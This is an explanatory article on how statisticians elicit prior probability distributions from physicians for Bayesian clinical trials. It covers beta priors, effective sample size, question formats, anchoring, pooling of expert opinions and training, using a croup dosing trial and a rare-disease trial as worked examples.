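# Asking physicians for prior probabilities in Bayesian clinical trials: training, remote workshops and the choice between expert opinion and published evidence

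## What a prior does in a clinical trial, and why physicians are asked for one

A randomised controlled trial assigns patients by chance to one of two or more treatment groups, called arms, and compares what happens to them. When the outcome either happens or does not, such as a relapse or a return to hospital, the trial compares outcome rates, meaning the share of patients in each arm who have the outcome. A trial can only estimate these rates. If 10 of 100 patients relapse, the true rate may be 10%, but a true rate of 8% or 13% could easily produce the same count.

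Most trials estimate the rate only from their own patients. In a Bayesian trial, the statistician first writes down, before anyone enrols, how probable each possible rate is, given what people already know. This is the prior distribution, or prior. The trial's data then update it to give the posterior distribution, which is the trial's result. The prior can come from earlier trials or from the physicians who treat the disease. Elicitation is a structured procedure for turning the physicians' judgement into a probability distribution.

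Emergency departments use the steroid dexamethasone to treat croup, a childhood illness that causes a barking cough. The Croup Dosing Trial, now in preparation, will test whether 0.15 mg per kilogram of body weight works as well as the usual 0.60 mg, judged by how many children return within seven days. To get a prior, Jiang, Aregbesola and colleagues (2026), in *Remote, bivariate expert elicitation to determine the prior probability distribution*, described a typical patient to twelve emergency physicians and asked how many out of 100 such children would return under each dose. The pooled answers centred on about 6 in 100 for the usual dose and 8 in 100 for the lower one.

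### Updating a prior by hand

Bayes' theorem updates the prior using the trial's data. It multiplies the prior probability of each possible value of the rate by the probability of seeing the data if that value were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose that only two return rates are possible, 5% and 10%, and that a physician gives them probabilities of 75% and 25%. Then 10 of the first 100 children come back. The probability of that count is about 1.7% if the true rate is 5% and about 13.2% if it is 10%. Multiplying each by the physician's probability for that rate gives about 0.013 (0.75 × 0.017) for the lower rate and 0.033 (0.25 × 0.132) for the higher. After rescaling so that the two add up to 1, the 10% rate has a probability of about 72%. Starting from equal probabilities would have given about 89%, so the physician's opinion still affects the result,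 but the data have outweighed it.

Real rates can take any value between 0 and 100%, so the prior has to be a curve. For outcome rates the usual choice is the beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which is easiest to read as a record of imagined patients, a of whom had the event and b of whom did not. Beta(6, 94) stands for 100 imagined children of whom 6 came back. The height of the curve at a rate p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), and the probability of k events among n real patients is proportional to p^k × (1−p)^(n−k). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), which counts the real patients together with the imagined ones.

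If a statistician starts from Beta(6, 94) and then observes 100 children with 10 returns, the posterior is Beta(16, 184). Its mean is 16 out of 200, or 8%, halfway between the 6% of the prior and the 10% of the data, because the prior is equivalent to 100 imagined children, as many as were observed.

A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, usually 95%, under a given distribution. For Beta(6, 94) it runs from 2.3% to 11.4%. For the posterior it runs from 4.7% to 12.1%, which is narrower, as expected with data from 100 more patients.

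The number of imagined patients is the prior effective sample size, and it determines how far the data can move the result. Here are three priors with the same centre, 6%, after the same 100 real children with 10 returns:

| Prior | Imagined patients | Posterior | Centre of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.6, 9.4) | 10 | Beta(10.6, 99.4) | 9.6% |
| Beta(6, 94) | 100 | Beta(16, 184) | 8.0% |
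| Beta(60, 940) | 1,000 | Beta(70, 1,030) | 6.4% |

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance for drug makers, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), also uses effective sample size, which it defines as the information in a distribution expressed as an equivalent number of patients. Outside the simple beta case, there are several ways to compute it, and they can give different results.

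Physicians set this number unknowingly, through the width of the range they give. In the croup exercise, one physician's final answer for the usual dose had a mean of 3.6% and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.5 percentage points. For a beta distribution, that is equivalent to data from about 156 imagined children. Another physician's answer had a mean of 11.4% and a standard deviation of 7.6 points, equivalent to about 16 children. Both answered the same question on the same form, but the first answer implied about ten times as much evidence as the second.

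### Planning a trial and analysing it

Trialists use a design prior to plan a trial, above all to choose how many patients it needs. At the end, the statistician combines an analysis prior with the data. The two priors can be the same distribution, as Jiang and colleagues intend for theirs, but they do not have to be. The FDA expects trialists to try a range of design priors, including pessimistic ones, with a single analysis prior fixed in advance.

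Planners conventionally assume one size of benefit and calculate how many patients would give the trial, say, a 90% chance of detecting it. But the actual benefit may be different. Assurance is the probability that the trial will succeed, averaged over the design prior. Suppose the planners give a treatment a 60% probability of working as hoped and a 40% probability of doing nothing. If a trial of a certain size would succeed 90% of the time when the treatment works and 5% of the time when it does not, its assurance is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 56%. Adding patients could not raise the assurance above 62%, because there is a 40% chance that the treatment does nothing.

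Because of this ceiling, the croup team aimed for 80% of the maximum possible assurance, which required 1,850 children with a non-inferiority margin of four percentage points. The margin is the largest loss of benefit at which the low dose still counts as no worse than the usual one.

A bad design prior makes the trial too small or needlessly expensive, but the analysis can still be sound. A bad analysis prior directly affects the result, and how much it matters depends on the size of the trial. A prior that carries the weight of 16 patients has little influence in a trial of 1,850 but a great deal in a trial of 40.

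### Good and bad calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. A physician who gives 95% ranges for many quantities is well calibrated if about 95 in every 100 ranges contain the true value. If only 60 do, the physician is overconfident and the ranges are too narrow. A single range cannot show whether a physician is well calibrated, because it either contains the true value or doesn't. Calibration is also different from knowledge, since someone who answered "between 0 and 100%" to every question would never miss but would give trial planners no useful information.

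Overconfidence worries statisticians because halving the width of a beta distribution's range roughly quadruples its effective sample size, the number of patients the prior counts for. If a physician's knowledge supports a range of 2.3% to 11.4% for the return rate, the prior should count for 100 patients. If the physician instead gives a range half as wide, it counts for roughly 400, about 300 more than the physician's knowledge justifies.

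This is hard to catch in time, because the trial is run to answer an open question and there is usually nothing to check a physician's range against until the data come in. In *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for people running trials in rare diseases, Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026) accept this as a limit of the whole method and recommend comparing the prior with the trial's data afterwards.

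### When trialists turn to physicians

The case for asking physicians for a prior is strongest in rare diseases. The MYPAN trial compared two treatments for polyarteritis nodosa, an inflammation of the blood vessels that occasionally affects children. A conventional calculation called for 513 patients, but the investigators expected to recruit 40. Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues (2015), in *Elicitation of expert prior opinion*, therefore convened a meeting of specialists to elicit a prior, so that data from those few patients would add to existing knowledge.

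Priors carry the most weight in trials of rare diseases. However, Morgan, Wason and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* that specialists in these diseases may have seen few cases themselves, so their judgements may vary more and be less certain.

Trialists also ask physicians for priors when earlier trials are few or inconclusive, which was the reason in croup. The physicians there had all received a clinical trial report and a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier trials) to read beforehand, so the prior mixes published evidence with clinical judgement in unknown proportions.

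Sometimes evidence exists but comes from a setting that differs from the trial's. The FDA says old data may lose relevance because of differences in patients, in how investigators measure the outcome, and in standard care over time. A physician who works where the trial will run can in principle correct for these differences. Jiang and colleagues wanted their croup prior to represent all four countries in the trial, and invited 33 experts from Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand, but the twelve who took part were all Canadian or American.

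Guidance differs on whether to ask physicians for priors about new treatments. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, a 2026 guide to the FDA draft, lists novel mechanisms, along with ultra-rare diseases, among the situations that may call for expert elicitation. If no clinician has used the treatment, the rare-disease primer instead recommends eliciting only the outcome rate for the standard treatment and using a non-informative prior, which carries almost no weight, for the rest. The primer's advice seems safer, because a physician who has never prescribed a drug has no patients of their own to base an estimate on. Even in croup, where both doses are in use, only two of the twelve physicians had prescribed the lower dose in the past year, while all twelve had prescribed the usual one.

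### How often trials have used elicited priors

By 2010, reviewers had found 33 studies describing ways to elicit beliefs for Bayesian analysis. Four had formally tested validity (whether the method measures what it should), and two had tested reliability (whether it gives the same answer twice).

*Prior Elicitation for Use in Clinical Trial Design and Analysis* (Azzolina, Berchialla and colleagues, 2021) reviews literature from 1980 to November 2020 and classes 42 articles as dealing with clinical trials. Two were published from 1992 to 2000, ten from 2001 to 2008, fifteen from 2009 to 2016 and fifteen from 2017 to 2020. The count is generous because it includes theoretical papers, priors built from historical data and a study of where a threatened species of rock-wallaby is found.

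In October 2024, Morgan and colleagues applied stricter criteria, keeping only publications that elicited a distribution for a treatment effect, or for how far to rely on earlier data, and described the process well enough for others to follow. Of 366 records, they kept 41, dating from 1996 onwards. Of these, 22 reported training or preparing the experts (12 of the 14 on rare diseases and 10 of the 27 others). Most of the 41 publications gave little or no reason for the number of experts.

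The practice is much rarer among completed trials. *A systematic review of sample size determination in Bayesian randomized clinical trials* (Marks, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) examined 105 trials that had started recruiting since December 2009 and used Bayesian methods for their main analysis. Only 17 used an informative prior, meaning one that carries real information from outside the trial. Thirteen of those drew on historical data and three on expert opinion, and one trial reported a formal elicitation. Informative priors were also rare in trial planning. When Marks and colleagues extended the review to 164 trials in October 2025, seven had chosen their sample size by fully Bayesian methods, five of them by averaging over an informative prior.

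Part of the gap between 41 publications and one completed trial comes from different inclusion rules, since Morgan and colleagues counted methods papers and exercises for trials that had yet to run. Still, the gap suggests that most of what researchers know about elicitation comes from designing priors, and very little from using them in completed trials.

Bayesian trials in general report their priors inconsistently. Barret, Liaigre and colleagues (2025), in *Priors and decision thresholds*, reviewed 69 drug trials containing 91 comparisons and found the prior described with its parameters in 59% of them, so for the rest a reader could not repeat the analysis. Elicitations also follow no common procedure. Of five rare-disease examples in the primer, four used no established framework and the fifth reused the MYPAN method. Morgan and colleagues, however, classed over half of the publications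 they reviewed as using some variation of SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a facilitated procedure with individual judgements and group discussion, though that share evidently depends heavily on how loose a variation one accepts.

### Three views

Researchers who value physicians' judgement disagree about how to elicit it. Morgan and colleagues regard training as essential and prefer experts to answer face to face, where they can ask what a question means, because experts who fill in a questionnaire alone sometimes answer on the wrong scale. The croup team holds that intensive training and travel can be infeasible for working clinicians spread over several countries. It ran 90-minute sessions by video, following an earlier bronchiolitis study by Lan, Plint and colleagues (2022), *Remote, real-time expert elicitation to determine the prior probability distribution*. Others think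 a prior should summarise evidence from published trials. Even the rare-disease primer, which recommends elicitation when past studies are lacking, describes those studies as the ideal source.

Which view is right depends on questions of fact. If training does not make physicians' probabilities more accurate, the case for long preparation is weak. If remote sessions and group discussion make those probabilities more alike but no more accurate, the narrow prior a workshop produces deserves less weight than it gets. The case for published evidence depends on whether priors built from it are closer to the eventual trial results than elicited priors are. These questions matter only to the extent that the choice of prior changes a trial's size or conclusion.

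## How a physician's answers become a probability distribution

In the croup exercise, each physician typed three numbers per dose into a web page, and software drew a beta curve from them. Before that, a statistician had to decide what to ask about, how to phrase the question and what kind of curve to fit. Afterwards, someone had to merge twelve curves into one. The choice of merging method alone can change the weight of the prior more than fivefold, even when the physicians' answers stay the same.

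### Something a physician could count

*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) compared 16 sets of elicitation guidelines and found few points on which they all agreed. One was that statisticians should break complicated quantities into simpler ones that an expert could observe.

The croup question, about how many of 100 similar children would return, follows this advice. *Remote, bivariate prior elicitation for a Bayesian non-inferiority randomized controlled trial* (2026), the journal version of Jiang and colleagues' report, describes the example child as a one-year-old boy with mild to moderate croup.

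Lan and colleagues, whose bronchiolitis workshops were the model for this question, felt that 100 imagined patients were enough for the answers to reflect uncertainty about the rate rather than chance variation. That is doubtful when rates are low. Suppose a physician is certain that the true rate is 6%. Out of 100 children, between 2 and 11 would come back about 95% of the time. A physician who takes the question literally could therefore answer "between 2 and 11", and the software would treat this certain physician as having only 100 patients' worth of evidence. Asking about 1,000 children would reduce the problem, since chance variation would then be only about 1.5 percentage points either way.

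Treatment effects are harder to ask about because a physician sees whether a child returns but never sees an odds ratio (the odds of an outcome under one treatment divided by the odds under the other). Jiang and colleagues therefore asked for the rate in each arm. *Elicitation of expert prior opinion* explains how the MYPAN team, whose trial compared the newer drug mycophenolate with the standard cyclophosphamide, estimated the odds ratio indirectly. Each physician gave the probability that mycophenolate was better and the probability that it was worse, and the statisticians worked out which curve for the odds ratio matched those answers. One physician answered 63% and 5%, while a more sceptical one answered 10% and 50%.

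In the bronchiolitis trial, the placebo rate was hard to ask about because no emergency department offers placebo. Lan and colleagues asked about ordinary supportive care instead and assumed that the placebo arm would have the same rate.

### How to phrase the question

Researchers have tried at least six formats:

| Format | What the expert supplies | Where researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Range and best guess | Lowest plausible, highest plausible and most likely value | Croup, bronchiolitis |
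| Quartiles | Minimum, maximum, median, and the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarter | The SHELF framework |
| Best guess and one threshold | Most likely value, and a value that the true rate exceeds with probability 0.75 | MYPAN |
| Chips in bins | 20 stickers, each worth 5% probability, placed on a scale from 0 to 100% | Nephrotic syndrome in children |
| Virtual patients | 100 imagined patients spread over 12 ranges of treatment difference | Migraine |
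| Imagined trial results | A best guess after each of 16 made-up results | Stroke rehabilitation |

The range format is quick, but it relies on everyone meaning the same thing by "plausible". The croup software treated the two ends as a 95% interval. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, tested how people understand such limits by asking participants in one of his training courses to plan a taxi ride to Heathrow that normally takes 33 minutes. Half first gave a time they were 95% confident of beating, and the others first gave a time they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people give a limit they think is very likely to hold, whatever percentage the statistician has in mind.

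The weight of the prior depends a good deal on the confidence level attached to the physician's range. If "2 to 11 out of 100" is a 95% interval, the prior carries as much weight as data from about 100 patients. If the physician meant a 99% interval, it should count for roughly 170 patients, and if the range really deserves only 80% confidence, for roughly 43.

Quartiles avoid these small probabilities. The physician first names a median, a rate that the truth is equally likely to be above or below, and then splits each half evenly again. Each judgement is an even bet, which people find easier than judging a 2.5% chance. However, the resulting prior can be sensitive to rounding. For the Beta(6, 94) curve the three answers would be 4.3%, 5.7% and 7.4%, but a physician thinking in whole patients out of 100 would say 4, 6 and 7. Saying 8 instead of 7 would cut the weight of the prior by over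 40%. Quartiles seem better suited to outcomes that are neither rare nor nearly universal.

The MYPAN format uses the fewest numbers. A most likely value and one threshold are just enough to determine a beta distribution, so the answers can never contradict each other, and they cannot reveal a misunderstanding. The MYPAN team therefore added two more questions as a check.

Thall, Ursino and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian treatment comparison using parametric mixture priors computed from elicited histograms*, used stickers to obtain a prior for a 70-patient trial of mycophenolate and cyclophosphamide in idiopathic nephrotic syndrome, a childhood kidney disease. After an explanation at a planning meeting, 17 physicians each received 40 stickers, 20 for each drug, to place on a printed scale of bins five percentage points wide. Each physician thus built a bar chart of their own opinion without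 needing to know what a percentile is. Some used fewer than 20 stickers, and the statisticians scaled their charts up. Bins this wide suit response rates around 30% to 60%, but in croup, an opinion running from 2% to 11% would fill only three of them.

Bins also introduce a bias, because people tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they see. O'Hagan asked course participants how many medals China would win at the next Olympics. Those who saw a single category for "less than 60" gave it an average probability of 7.7%, while those who saw it split in two gave the two parts a combined average of 10.4%. The sample was again small, but the result fits older experiments. The bias pushes probability towards the unlikely categories, so it may partly offset overconfidence, but any offset is accidental and its size depends on how the statistician drew the bins.

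In the migraine trial, 11 investigators each distributed 100 "virtual patients" over possible differences between the two arms, from more than 20 points worse to more than 20 points better. The term is a little misleading, because each virtual patient represents one percentage point of belief, not a person who gets better or doesn't. *Incorporating External Information in Analyses of Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2013) lists all the answers. One investigator split the 100 evenly between better and worse, and two others put 95 on the better side. On average, the investigators put about 80 there.

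### Judging imagined trial results

The newest format does not use ranges. Ouyang, Zhan and Wong (2024), in *Priors from Envisioned Posterior Judgments*, argue that people are comfortable giving best guesses but not stating how sure they are. They therefore ask only for best guesses and infer the uncertainty from how much those guesses change in response to imagined data.

The example was a trial of an exercise programme after stroke, and the unknown quantity was how much the average distance patients walk in six minutes would change over a year under usual care. Suppose a clinician expects no change, but revises this to 5 metres when asked to imagine that 10 patients improved by 10 metres on average. The new answer is halfway between the original guess and the data, so the prior must weigh as much as 10 patients. If the clinician then imagines 30 patients with the same average improvement,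 the answer should be 7.5 metres, because the data now outweigh the prior three to one. If the clinician says 5 metres again, that implies a prior that weighs as much as 30 patients, which contradicts the first answer. The software looks for the prior that comes closest to all 16 answers, and the remaining mismatch measures how inconsistent the clinician was.

Ten clinicians, two physicians and eight physical therapists, tried this without training in probability. The priors inferred from their first answers had standard deviations ranging from 0.2 to 118.6 metres. The widest prior came from a clinician who had apparently misunderstood the task, and the narrowest came from the most consistent clinician, who was implausibly sure that almost nothing would change. After written feedback, seven clinicians revised their answers, and consistency improved substantially.

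It is hard to know how much that improvement means, because anyone could follow the feedback without consulting their beliefs. Clinicians were told to keep each answer between their first guess and the imagined data, and to move closer to the data as the number of patients grew. Consistent answers can also be inaccurate, as the clinician with the 0.2-metre prior shows. Still, unlike the others, this format tests whether the expert would accept the conclusion that the prior and the data together imply.

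### Why the range comes before the best guess

In the croup and bronchiolitis tools, physicians gave the lowest and highest plausible values first and the most likely value last. This order is meant to reduce anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand and adjust too little. A physician who has just said "6" will set a range too close to 6. Starting with the extremes makes the physician think about what could bring back 15 children, or only one, before choosing a most likely number.

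O'Hagan has good evidence that anchoring occurs. He asked people on ten courses for the probability that more than 8 million people in England and Wales had described themselves as Muslim in the 2011 census, and for the probability that more than 2 million had. About 90 people answered in each order. Those who were asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities for both, and the pattern held across the courses, with a single reversal in one of them.

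That experiment does not show that asking for the range first produces better ranges. An upper limit can also act as an anchor, so the hope must be that a low anchor and a high one pull in opposite directions. Bojke and colleagues also report the advice to ask for the lower bound, upper bound and median separately, but found that such recommendations mostly rest on anecdote. The MYPAN physicians gave their best guess first and still ended up with a very wide prior for the standard drug, equivalent to data from about five patients. Several croup physicians gave the range first, and their priors were equivalent to data from more than 100 patients.

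### From a mean and a spread to imagined patients

A beta curve has only two adjustable numbers, a and b, but a physician who gives a range and a best guess has supplied three. Usually no beta curve matches all three exactly, so the software picks a close one. A range of 2% to 11% with a best guess of 5% fits well, because Beta(6, 94) peaks at 5.1% and has a 95% interval from 2.3% to 11.4%. The same range with a best guess of 9% fits poorly, because beta curves for low rates always have their longer tail on the right, and this answer requires it on the left.

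When the physician's answers are in bins, the statistician looks for the curve whose probabilities are closest to the physician's chart. Thall and colleagues squared the difference between the curve and the chart in each of the 20 bins and chose the values of a and b that made the sum of these squares smallest.

However the statistician arrives at the curve, its weight follows from its mean and standard deviation. A beta curve with mean m has a variance (the square of the standard deviation, SD) of m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1). Rearranging gives the number of imagined patients:

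a + b = m(1 − m)/SD² − 1

Jiang and colleagues published the mean and SD of every physician's curve, so anyone can do this calculation. One physician's final answer for the usual dose had a mean (m) of 5.81% and an SD of 2.21%. Then m(1 − m) is 0.0581 × 0.9419, or 0.0547, and SD² is 0.000488. Dividing the first by the second gives 112, and subtracting one leaves 111 imagined children. Multiplying 111 by the mean gives a, the number who came back, which is about 6.5.

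| Whose answer | Mean | SD | Beta curve | Imagined children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician 5, usual dose | 5.81% | 2.21% | Beta(6.5, 104.6) | 111 |
| Physician 9, usual dose | 6.53% | 1.91% | Beta(10.9, 155.4) | 166 |
| Physician 7, lower dose | 15.80% | 13.03% | Beta(1.1, 5.8) | 7 |
| Physician 12, lower dose | 8.97% | 2.03% | Beta(17.7, 179.5) | 197 |
| All twelve pooled, usual dose | 8.01% | 6.22% | Beta(1.4, 16.6) | 18 |

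Of the final answers, the one about the lower dose carried the most weight, equivalent to data from 197 children. That is a lot of certainty about a treatment most of the group did not use, though it may be a sound judgement based on the published evidence everyone had read.

### Showing the curve back

Few physicians would recognise Beta(17.7, 179.5) as their own opinion, so the statistician has to show them what it means. The croup tool plotted the curve as soon as a physician entered the three numbers, and the physician could change them until the curve looked right. The R package *Tools to Support the Sheffield Elicitation Framework*, which SHELF users run during the meeting, also reports percentiles of the fitted curve that the expert never stated, which helps catch a bad fit.

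MYPAN went further by having each physician sit down with a statistician, who showed the effective sample size of the answer and what the prior would become after various imagined results from the 40 patients. When the group saw how many patients' data its opinion on the two drugs' relative merits was equivalent to, it lowered its certainty. Effective sample size seems the most useful thing to show a physician, since clinicians know what a trial of 200 children involves and will hesitate to claim that their opinion carries as much information.

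Physicians can revise their answers at this point or after a group discussion, as they did in the croup and bronchiolitis workshops. Both teams also emailed the pooled curves to their physicians for comment. None commented, which might mean that they agreed or that they were too busy to reply.

### Combining the experts

The pooled croup prior carries as much information as data from 18 children would. Ten of the twelve physicians' individual answers for the usual dose carry more information than that, and the median is equivalent to 50 children. Linear pooling can therefore leave a trial with less prior information when more physicians are asked.

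In linear pooling, the height of the pooled curve at each possible rate is a weighted average of the heights of the physicians' curves, usually with equal weights. The pooled mean is the same weighted average of the physicians' means. The pooled variance is the average of the physicians' own variances plus the variance of their means around the pooled mean, so it includes both each physician's uncertainty and the disagreement between them.

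Among the physicians' final estimates for the usual dose, the lowest had a mean of 3.61% and an SD of 1.49, and the highest had a mean of 14.58% and an SD of 5.10.

- The pooled mean is (3.61 + 14.58)/2, or 9.1%.
- The average of their variances is (1.49² + 5.10²)/2, or 14.1.
- Each mean lies about 5.49 points from the pooled mean, so disagreement adds 5.49², or 30.1.
- The total variance is 44.2, and its square root gives an SD of 6.6 points.

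Disagreement between the two physicians accounts for 68% of the variance of the pooled distribution. One physician's answers carry as much information as data from 156 children would, and the other's as much as data from 47, but the pooled distribution carries only as much as data from 18. It has two peaks, near 3% and 13%, and its mean falls in the dip between them.

This pair is the extreme case. Across all twelve physicians, disagreement accounts for only about 29% of the variance of an equal-weight pool, and the rest comes from each physician's own uncertainty.

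Logarithmic pooling multiplies the curves together instead of adding them. With equal weights, it takes their geometric mean and rescales it, which for beta curves amounts to averaging the a's and averaging the b's. The same two physicians produce roughly Beta(6.2, 95.1), with a mean of 6.1%, an SD of 2.4 points and a weight of 101 imagined children, compared with 18 under linear pooling. Although the two physicians disagree sharply, the logarithmic pool gives a fairly confident prior between their two estimates.

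Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, chose linear pooling partly because a logarithmic pool can put most of its probability on values that no expert thinks likely. A logarithmic pool also gives a value zero probability if any one expert does, whatever the other experts think. Lan and colleagues preferred the linear pool because it can dampen overconfidence and is easy to compute. They accepted a less informative prior because they expected the trial's data to make up for it.

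The experts' weights need not be equal. In the Classical Method, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed, experts first answer seed questions whose answers the organisers know. Each expert receives a calibration score, which depends on how well their stated probabilities match how often the true answers fall in each range, and an information score, which rises as the ranges get narrower. The weight is the product of the two scores, and anyone below a calibration cutoff gets a weight of zero. If one expert scores 0.5 for calibration and 1 for information, and another scores 0.1 and 2, the products are 0.5 and 0.2, which become weights of 71% and 29% when rescaled to add up to 100%.

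The reliability of the scores depends on the number of seed questions. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration between experts would take 1,546 judgements, but busy clinicians can hardly manage more than ten or twenty in an elicitation. Whether the weighting makes priors more accurate is a separate question.

The experts can also agree on one distribution themselves instead of having a formula combine their curves. In a SHELF meeting, they compare their individual curves, argue, and then settle on a shared one. The facilitator asks them to describe what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so a stubborn expert can agree to the curve without conceding the argument.

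After a night's reflection, the MYPAN physicians also agreed on a most likely remission rate of 70% for cyclophosphamide, with a 90% interval from 30% to 91%. Their opinion about how the two drugs compared was much firmer, equivalent to data from 39 patients on each treatment. The trial was expected to enrol 20 per arm.

O'Hagan asks of any combined prior, "Whose probability distribution is this?" A prior pooled by formula is nobody's belief, and a consensus prior might be the group's belief but may also be a compromise that no member holds. Lan and colleagues present their pooled bronchiolitis prior, which had several peaks, as a record of differing views and not as the opinion of an impartial observer. That seems a reasonable choice for a large trial that has to persuade physicians who disagree. In a trial of 40 patients, a prior that mostly records disagreement may add too little to justify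 the effort.

### Why the answers for the two arms go together

A physician who expects many children to return on the usual dose also expects many to return on the lower dose. In the final croup answers, the correlation between the physicians' means for the two doses is about 0.91. In the first round, one physician gave the same distribution for both doses.

A physician's answers for the two doses are linked partly because of anchoring, since a physician who has just answered for one dose will use that answer as a starting point for the other. But the answers would be linked even for a physician with no biases, because some factors would raise or lower the return rate whichever dose the child had received. The croup group discussed the time of year, how virulent the virus was and how easily families could see their own doctor instead of returning to the emergency department.

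The bronchiolitis team treated the two arms as independent and said that this might be wrong. The croup team used a bivariate prior, a single joint distribution for both rates, which they built with Thall and colleagues' method. It works like this:

1. Fit a beta curve to each physician's answer for each arm.
2. Give each physician a hidden "physician effect", a random amount that shifts both arms together. A second hidden effect makes both curves wider or narrower.
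3. Average over all the values the hidden effects could take. The two rates are independent for any given value of the effects, but averaging makes them correlated, because a shift that raises one raises the other.
4. Combine the physicians' joint distributions by linear pooling.

Suppose a physician's curves centre on 6% and 8%. A physician effect that adds 0.5 to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) moves the centres to about 9.5% and 12.5%, and an effect of −0.5 moves them to about 3.7% and 5.0%. Physicians can't report the size of their own effect, so Thall and colleagues estimate how much these effects vary by comparing the physicians with each other.

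One version of the method also uses facts about the physicians, such as years of experience and number of patients seen. It uses each physician's answers only to help estimate patterns across the group, so two physicians with the same background get the same prior even if their answers differ. The croup team's method included such facts, which probably explains why their pooled prior for the usual dose has an SD of 6.22 points, while a plain average of the twelve curves has an SD of about 5.3.

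Thall and colleagues simulated their 70-patient trial with three ways of weighting the physicians: equally, by experience, and by how closely their answers matched the trial's own data. The last is questionable because it uses the data twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it. The weights made almost no difference. Whether the method used the physicians' backgrounds mattered more. When mycophenolate was 20 points worse in the simulation, the typical posterior probability that it was at most five points worse was 38% to 39% without the backgrounds and 51% to 55% with them.

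The correlation matters because the trial estimates the difference between the arms. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the product of the correlation and the two SDs. In croup the SDs are 6.22 and 7.27 points. With no correlation, the SD of the difference would be √(6.22² + 7.27²), or 9.6 points. With the published correlation of 0.40, it is √(6.22² + 7.27² − 2 × 0.40 × 6.22 × 7.27), or 7.4 points, which agrees with the 7.42 that Jiang and colleagues report. Ignoring the correlation would have made the physicians look less sure about the difference than they were.

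The published table and the preprint by Jiang and colleagues both misprint the pooled mean for the lower dose as 1.00%. It should be 10.0%, since the usual dose has a mean of 8.01% and the mean difference is 1.98 points. A mean of 1.00% is also impossible given the table's median of 8.19%, because a rate with an even chance of exceeding 8.19% must average at least about 4.1%.

A simpler way to link two arms is the Gaussian copula in the SHELF software, which joins two finished curves with a chosen correlation and leaves the curves unchanged. The statistician can get the correlation by also asking the physician how likely it is that both rates are above the physician's medians or both are below. An answer of 50% means no correlation, and 63% means a correlation of about 0.40.

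Researchers can also ask physicians directly for the difference between the two rates, as in the migraine trial. Xie and colleagues show that this difference cannot be updated on its own, because the probability of the data depends on both rates. They therefore took the control rate from earlier trials and built a joint prior.

Xie and colleagues found that, even with a joint prior, the posterior estimate of the difference can fall outside the range between the prior's estimate and the data's. Suppose the prior puts the control rate at 20%, with the weight of 100 patients, and the treatment rate at 30%, with the weight of only 10. The trial then finds 40% and 50% among 100 patients in each arm. The gap is 10 points in both the prior and the data, yet the posterior rates are 30% and 48%, a gap of 18, because the data shift the lighter prior much more. Some croup physicians gave their two answers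 very unequal weights. Physician 12's answers had the weight of 51 children for the usual dose and 197 for the lower one.

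## The case for training experts first and meeting in person

Physician 12 in the croup exercise may have known four times as much about the lower dose as about the usual one, or may have typed a narrower range for the lower dose without much thought. Nobody can tell which from the numbers alone, so researchers who favour training and face-to-face meetings want a statistician to find out before the physician's answer goes into a trial.

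### Knowing a disease and stating a probability

A specialist can know a disease thoroughly and still be bad at expressing that knowledge as probabilities. Bojke and colleagues make this point about health professionals in general, who rarely have much training in statistics. They advise choosing experts for their knowledge of patients and teaching them about probability on the day of the elicitation. They wrote for health technology assessment, in which public bodies decide whether a treatment is worth its cost, but much the same physicians supply priors for trials.

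Without training, a physician may misunderstand the statistician's question. Bojke and colleagues warn that experts may report how much patients vary when asked how uncertain they are about a rate. Suppose a rheumatologist believes that 70% of children with a disease go into remission, and the statistician asks for a range around that figure. The rheumatologist may think of children who recovered within weeks and others who never did, and give a very wide range. But children would differ just as much even if everyone knew the rate was exactly 70%. The software treats the wide range as doubt about the rate and gives the prior too little weight.

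Overconfidence has the opposite effect, making experts' ranges too narrow. In some of the studies that *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* draws on, perhaps as few as 65% of people's 95% ranges contained the true value. O'Hagan suggests that experts may feel a narrow range shows expertise, and that they rely on mental shortcuts that work well for routine questions, but a statistician's questions are seldom routine. He also suggests that the studies may overstate the effect, because researchers may choose test questions with surprising answers, which would make anybody's ranges look too narrow.

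Memory also biases estimates, because people judge an event more probable when they can easily recall examples. A specialist who sees one case every two years may remember the most recent child far better than the five before.

A statistician who has only the answers cannot tell whether a physician gave a narrow range out of overconfidence or because they have treated hundreds of patients. This seems to be the best argument for having the two meet in person, and it holds even if training does little for accuracy.

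Bojke and colleagues call training crucial, but they found only weak evidence that it improves accuracy in health care. Most of that evidence came from other fields and suggested that training can reduce anchoring, overconfidence and confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits what one already believes). Their recommendation therefore rests mainly on an account of what goes wrong without training.

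### What the training covers

Bojke and colleagues recommend telling every expert what the task requires, how the session will run and what the questions will be, then giving them an example and some practice questions. Training should focus on expressing uncertainty and on the biases likely to arise. After a pilot with a few experts, at least five others should take part, each answering alone before any group discussion. Bojke and colleagues recommend meeting face to face where possible so that a facilitator can deliver the training in person, but accept video where practical constraints require it. They suggest that chips in bins may suit experts who cannot have face-to-face training.

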